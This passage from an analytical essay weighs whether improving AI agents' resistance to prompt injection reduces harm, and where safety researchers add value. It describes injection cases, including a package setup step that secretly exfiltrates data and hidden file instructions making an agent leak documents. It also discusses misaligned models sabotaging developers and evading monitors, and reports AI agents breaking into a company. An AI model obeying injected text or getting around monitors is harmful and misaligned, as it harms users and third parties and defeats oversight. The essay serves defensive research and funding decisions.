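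Cappelen and colleagues also suggest a more ordinary mechanism, in which AI that seems safe attracts funding and so develops faster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly assumes that buyers are unlikely to want a self-driving car unless it performs well and is safe. Companies that sell agents agree that safeguards speed up adoption, but they regard this as a benefit. In *Running auto mode in production*, a post for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) describes human review of every command as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, saying that Opus 5's resistance to injection excited him more than any of its scores.

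The best reply to the worry about speed is that agents will get the access anyway. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, a commenter who proposes alignment methods accepts that the paper's argument applies to his own work, but points out that people seem to be rushing ahead even without knowing of any promising methods. If that is true of agents, *h* is close to 1 and withholding resistance would only make failures more frequent.

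### Agents that are already exposed

Many developers had turned off their own protection before auto mode became the default, because a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts off. Auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, so it restores a check that developers with such rules had effectively disabled. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

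For these users, *g* can't grow much because they have few permissions left to grant. In the 72-scenario test that Anthropic commissioned, 19.03% of attack attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when Codex had full access, and 5.83% succeeded when OpenAI's Auto-review was on. This suggests that a developer who had already given Codex full access would get an *r* of about 3.3 with almost no new exposure. The exact figure may not hold, because Anthropic was paying for a test of a competitor's product and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

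This protection could be weaker than users think. One Anthropic employee joked that the company should have titled its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation that it stops injection. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a particular program before running the tests. The program secretly sends out all the data it can find. The step looks like routine setup, and Willison isn't sure how any version of auto mode could block it. He would rather restrict what agents can reach. A developer who gave up her sandbox because she trusted auto mode could have a larger expected loss, even though auto mode stops most attacks.

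### Vulnerability as a brake

As with SQL injection, the harm from hijacked agents often falls on users and third parties rather than on the people who decide how fast the technology spreads. This weakens the case for leaving agents easy to hijack, which someone who wants them to spread more slowly might prefer.

Vulnerability to prompt injection also holds back the organisations that would have used agents most carefully. A hospital with a competent security team is likely to notice the danger and wait, while a small firm without one is more likely to connect the agent to all its systems. A law that required testing before an agent could handle patient records would slow adoption without any records having to be lost first.

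The best argument for letting vulnerability slow adoption is that people learn from failures. Willison has predicted a "challenger disaster" for coding agents in 2026, named after the space shuttle that broke up in 1986, though he hopes he is wrong. A failure on that scale might lead to rules that argument alone could not. Cappelen and colleagues consider a related idea, that a climber who breaks her ankle learns more than one who is barely hurt, but they doubt that institutions could learn fast enough to keep up. Stolen email also often goes unnoticed, so no one learns from the theft. Gartner's advice to block AI browsers suggests that some buyers will wait without having suffered a loss themselves. Vulnerability does slow adoption somewhat, but it is a harmful and poorly targeted way to do so.

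### What research on risk compensation predicts

Risk compensation is the tendency to behave less carefully when a safety measure reduces the danger. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of car safety regulation. He treated the response as rational, because a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to slow down. In 1982, Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, in which people adjust their behaviour to return to a target level of risk. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) gives the example of drivers who respond to seat belts, airbags and anti-lock brakes by speeding and following too closely, until deaths return to their previous level.

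In the model of injection harm, Wilde's theory predicts that *h* equals *r*, so better resistance would leave losses from injection unchanged. With partial compensation, *h* would be larger than 1 but smaller than *r*, and losses would still fall. Neither version predicts that losses rise, which would require people to misjudge the danger or impose it on others. A driver who speeds because she is wearing a seat belt puts pedestrians, whom the belt doesn't protect, at greater risk. Similarly, a user who connects her agent to a shared company mailbox puts her colleagues' messages at risk.

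Later research gives only mixed support for compensation. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a 2004 study that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) reports that James Hedlund's 2000 review found compensation in some settings but not in others. Hedlund identified four factors: whether people can see the safety measure, how much they think it protects them, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation.

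These four factors suggest that companies are more likely than users to compensate for better resistance. A user can't see that her agent's attack success rate has dropped from 3.1% to 0.2%, but she can see that it has stopped asking for approval. The company has the test results, sets the defaults, and earns more when customers use its agents for longer. Its decision is closer to that of Peltzman's rational driver than to Wilde's target level of risk, except that other people bear most of the loss.

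There is less evidence about users. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or busy they are. This is consistent with compensation but doesn't measure it, because the researchers didn't compare people's behavior before and after a security improvement. Greater trust also doesn't always mean less care. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed wrong.

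Nearly all the research on risk compensation concerns injury and illness, which people have strong reasons to avoid. It gives good reason to expect that people will grant agents some extra access as they become more robust, but it can't establish how much. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses the example of seat belts to make the broader point that a more reliable component doesn't guarantee a safer system.

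### When each side is right

The answer depends most on whether companies wait for better resistance before granting a permission. If a permission is already widely used, as reading company email mostly is, better resistance mostly protects the people using it, and *h* is close to 1. If companies have withheld a permission entirely, it causes no losses now, and releasing it can only add some. The case for releasing it then has to rest on what the agent can usefully do with it. Making purchases without approval is closer to this second case, although some agents can already do it.

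The effect of better resistance also depends on whether users see the risk. People who see it clearly will give more access to models that resist injection better, which reduces the benefit of the improvement but shouldn't usually reverse it. People who never think about injection will extend access at the same pace either way, so for them the improvement is almost entirely a gain. The dangerous case is a user who believed in the risk, reads that someone has solved it, and then gives an agent access to everything, because her *h* could easily exceed *r*.

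Being able to withdraw access matters because a gain in resistance can disappear suddenly, as Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode showed. If a new attack brings *r* back to 1 after *g* has reached 4, losses from injection will be four times their original level until people withdraw the access. For this reason, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should be reversible and depend on current evidence.

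*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that most let users change permissions they had granted earlier, while few of the 21 research papers and open-source systems it surveyed did. A company that relies on an agent may still be reluctant to withdraw its permissions, even though changing the setting is easy. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight, and its staff review the finished work in the morning. If Nuro withdrew the agents' permissions after a new attack, someone would have to do that work during the day.

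## Whether safety-motivated researchers should work on prompt injection

Even if better resistance to prompt injection reduces harm on balance, a researcher who wants to make AI safer may add little by working on it, because the companies that sell agents have their own reasons to pay for the same work.

A problem is neglected when few people work on it compared with how much it matters. Neglectedness is a rough guide to a more exact question, which is what one more researcher would add given what companies and governments will fund anyway. If someone else would eventually do the same work, she only brings the result forward:

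contribution = *B* × *T*

*B* is the harm the work prevents each year, and *T* is how many years sooner the work gets done because of her. Suppose, with invented figures, that she builds a filter that prevents $10 million of theft a year, but a company would have built an equally good one three months later. Her contribution is $2.5 million. If she instead built a public test that prevents only $2 million of theft a year, but that nobody else would have built for another three years, her contribution would be $6 million.

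The formula leaves out how companies respond to free help. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI companies spend as much on safety as their commercial interests justify. If outsiders do some of that work, the companies can spend less and end up about as safe as before. This argument is probably too strong for prompt injection, since a cheaper defence could also lead a company to buy more protection. It is still a good reason to avoid projects that a company would finish on its own within a few months.

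### How crowded the field is

Investors and security companies have put a lot of money into protecting agents. By late 2025, eight security vendors had spent more than $2.0 billion in 18 months on start-ups that protect companies' AI systems, according to Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*. One of them, Cato Networks, paid $300–350 million for Aim Security, whose researchers had found EchoLeak. In September 2026 the start-up AIR Security announced $50 million in funding for a firewall that checks skills and MCP servers for malicious instructions (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). The next month Rein Security raised $25 million to secure AI agents (Wheatley, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*).

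Safety philanthropy is small by comparison. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months across 21 research areas (*A Call for AI Safety Research*). AIR Security alone raised more than that. But the security companies sell much more than injection defences, so their totals overstate the spending on this problem.

AI companies also do a lot of the work themselves. OpenAI trains its own automated attacker, and Anthropic hires outside testers. AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, sponsored the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, which had $40,000 in prizes. Seventeen of the paper's co-authors work at Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic. Another five work at UK AISI or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

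The US government is planning more research on resistance to deliberate attacks, as part of a broader programme by DARPA (the US military's research agency), CAISI and the National Science Foundation. DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026) sets out research challenges for the programme, drawing on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies.

Academics keep adding defences to a literature that Ma and colleagues call "large and fast-growing". *AlignSentinel* (February 2026) cited five earlier detectors, which typically flag any instruction in outside content, and proposed one that lets harmless instructions through. *LocalAlign* (May 2026) proposed training models on attacks whose intended result is close to the correct answer, because earlier training methods generalise poorly to such attacks.

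Much of this effort may be wasted. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, argues that vendors make their filters look good by testing them on fixed attacks written for other systems. He ran HackAPrompt, an early prompt injection competition, and considers most further research on attacks "almost entirely useless", because everyone already knows that any model can be broken. He wants more research on defences but sees no promising direction. Schulhoff sells courses and testing services, and he wrote before Opus 5 showed how far training could lower attack success rates. If he is right about the filters, the problem is still unsolved despite the crowded field, but another filter or attack would add little.

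### What safety funders pay for

Safety funders mostly leave injection filters to industry, though they support some theory and measurement. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) excludes input and output filters, near-term product engineering, and ad hoc attacks with no connection to the science of robustness. Its scope includes tests that stay valid when developers optimise against them. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* features a project called "Formalizing Prompt Injection Defenses".

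Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025) favours research on whether models keep rules that developers trained into them over research on rules given in a prompt, which it describes as the usual subject of injection research. It also favours studying failures that nobody provoked over studying attacks.

The British government funds research on both prompt injection and misalignment. UK AISI names attacks by third parties, including prompt injection, as one of three key challenges for its research on safeguards. Its Alignment Project, which offered grants of up to £1 million, covers only risks from misaligned AI systems, according to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. UK AISI's separate Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", so applicants have to judge for themselves whether their work would happen anyway.

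### Where commercial incentives fall short

Companies have the strongest reason to prevent harm that their customers notice. Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This made the commercial incentives for safety and security much stronger, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post. But the incident didn't involve prompt injection, so companies may spend the extra money on other problems.

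The uneven disclosure of test results in 2026 shows how incentives can fail. In February, VentureBeat compared what three companies had published about injection.

| | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Google, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success by surface | Published | Benchmark scores only | Relative improvements only |
| Effect of repeated attempts | Published, for 1 to 200 attempts | Not published | Not published |
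| Results with and without safeguards | Published | Not published | Not published |

By publishing its results, Anthropic gave journalists something to criticise. VentureBeat's article opens with the worst results for Opus 4.6, including a 57.1% attack success rate within 200 attempts with safeguards on. It gives no such figure for Gemini 3 because Google published none. A hurried reader might conclude that Claude was easier to hijack, although an earlier Gemini model had done far worse than an earlier Claude in Gray Swan's competition. Companies that expect this kind of coverage have a reason to publish less.

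The gap has since narrowed without much help from safety philanthropy. OpenAI published Gray Swan's results over 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, and Gray Swan now runs the leading models on the same tests for its public tracker. Buyers can add pressure, and VentureBeat advises them to ask every vendor for attack success rates for each surface. But Gray Swan also works with the companies it grades, and a tester can lose its independence altogether.

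Promptfoo, a start-up that makes testing tools, is an example. VentureBeat reports that in Promptfoo's independent test of GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time in conversations of several turns. OpenAI's own safety document had no equivalent figures. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to keep the tools open source. Outsiders can therefore still run the tests, but Promptfoo can no longer give an outside opinion on OpenAI's models.

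Commercial incentives lead security companies to test finished products, because finding a flaw in a famous product is good advertising. When Capsule Security launched in April 2026 with $7 million in funding, it published two reports on injection flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Cowork leak a user's documents through Anthropic's own web address, which the sandbox allowed.

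A start-up gets much less publicity from a test that finds nothing, or from a survey of how often twenty obscure products fail. Researchers without a product to sell could run those tests and surveys. They can also report failures that a success rate leaves out. For example, according to Willison, when Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code, Claude sometimes noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command.

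There is also a gap in defences that make an agent less useful, though mainly in their adoption. Companies do fund research on strict designs, such as Google DeepMind's CaMeL, but customers notice the tasks that such a design blocks and may never notice the thefts it prevents. Companies also have less reason to protect people who aren't their customers, such as friends whose emails are in a user's inbox.

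Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, get less protection from the leading companies' work. Their developers can't make users install filters, so the resistance has to come from the model itself. Dziemian and colleagues gave their full data only to UK AISI and CAISI. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and they published only 95 attacks, all on the open model Qwen. None of these worked on any closed model. Other developers can request a test on the full benchmark, but they can't train on it. A published training method such as *LocalAlign* may therefore help open-weight models more than it helps Claude or GPT.

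The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompt injections can spread from one agent to another. When they do, responsibility is hard to assign to any one company. If a shop's agent passes an injection to a customer's agent, each developer can blame the other. Schmidt Sciences asks for research on containing failures that spread between agents, and on tracing an agent's actions to an accountable person or organisation.

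### Whether the work helps with misaligned models

Open Philanthropy is less interested in prompt injection than in misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend without any attacker being involved. But it sees significant overlap between defences against prompt injection and AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to sabotage its developers.

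The argument that injection research transfers is most convincing for containment, because a system built to withstand a hijacked model also restricts a model with bad aims of its own. Adaptive evaluation transfers as a method, since control researchers also have one team attack a defence that another team built. Research on whom a model should obey may transfer too, because a model has to recognise its principals' authority before it can respect it, although a model that knows who its principals are could still deceive them.

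Open Philanthropy also says that defending in a control test is much easier than stopping injections, because the attacking side usually has to complete its sabotage before anyone catches it. A company can shut down its own model after catching it attempting sabotage, but a stranger can send another email if a filter blocks the first.

Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding and a chance *c* of alerting a monitor, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the first alert ends the attempts, then:

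P(success before an alert) = *p* ÷ (*p* + *c*)

With *p* at 1% and *c* at 20%, a misaligned model succeeds about 5% of the time. A stranger who can ignore the alerts and try 200 times succeeds 87% of the time. A monitor that hardly slows a stranger could therefore be valuable against a misaligned model, provided the company acts on the first alert, but someone who judged monitors only by their record against injection might reject it.

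In some ways a misaligned model is a harder opponent than a stranger who injects prompts. The stranger can only write text and hope that the agent reads it, while the model may know how the monitor works and can wait for a good opportunity. An injection filter does nothing against a misaligned model. Open Philanthropy is especially interested in tests that defenders can't win with ordinary security measures alone. Giving an agent read-only access to a mailbox is an excellent defence, but it is a poor research topic by that standard because it is an ordinary security measure.

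The transfer argument therefore supports work on containment and adaptive testing much more than work on filters. Even a containment design that resists injected text may still fail against a model that is trying to escape it, so it needs a separate test against such a model.

### Three projects compared

| Project | Who would probably do it anyway | What one more researcher could add | Use against misaligned models |
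|---|---|---|---|
| A better injection classifier | AI companies, start-ups and many academics | A few months' head start | Very little |
| An independent adaptive benchmark | Gray Swan and a few academic teams | Independence, regular updates and tests of finished products | The method transfers |
| Containment that assumes a hijacked model | Google DeepMind and academics | A design that companies would accept | Substantial, if the model can't get around it |

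The classifier is the weakest choice because AI companies can train their own on private attack data and test them on real traffic, which an outside researcher usually can't do. *AlignSentinel* addresses false alarms, which are a real problem, but companies already want to fix them because they annoy paying customers. A classifier for people who run open-weight models would be a better project, because no large company is responsible for protecting those users.

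The benchmark is a better choice, and a small team can build one. Ma and colleagues, who work at three universities, built AutoDojo and published its code, so a second benchmark of the same kind would add less than the first. But the Frontier Model Forum says many agent security problems still lack standard tests. Existing tests also need upkeep, and Dziemian and colleagues intend to update theirs every quarter through new competitions, but the updates depend on continued sponsorship.

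A benchmark also avoids the objection, raised in the Effective Altruism Forum post, that preventing visible incidents can remove the warnings that would lead governments to act. This objection counts against a classifier that stops small thefts, but a benchmark makes weaknesses easier to see.

The value of a containment design depends on whether companies use it. Suppose a design would prevent $20 million of theft a year if companies adopted it, and nobody else would produce it for three years. With a 10% chance of adoption, its expected value is $6 million, the same as that of the public test in the earlier example. With a 2% chance, it is $1.2 million, less than half the value of the filter.

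A researcher who chooses containment should therefore try to make it easier to install and reduce the number of tasks it prevents. Progent gives some reason for optimism because it is easier to install than CaMeL and, in Ma and colleagues' tests, was the only one of the five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini to also hold up against adaptive attacks.

### Who should leave it to industry

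Researchers who could do valuable work that no company would pay for should probably leave prompt injection to industry. The Effective Altruism Forum post recommends funding policy advocacy and research on how to verify international treaties. Someone who understands deceptive models would probably also contribute more by studying them than by improving injection resistance, which might mainly help companies give agents permissions they still withhold.

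Someone with a background in computer security may have less to offer on deceptive models, and her most likely alternative may be a job at a start-up that sells another filter. Work on independent testing or containment would be a better use of her skills.

A job on an AI company's security team is harder to judge. The company would fill the job anyway, so a researcher's contribution depends on how she differs from the next candidate. According to the post, it is important that people in such jobs care about safety itself and not only about scores that look good. A researcher who does might, for example, persuade the company to publish a bad result.

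UK AISI's condition for its grants is also a sensible test for an individual researcher. Before starting a project, she could ask people at several AI companies whether they expect to do the same work within a year. If so, she should choose another project.
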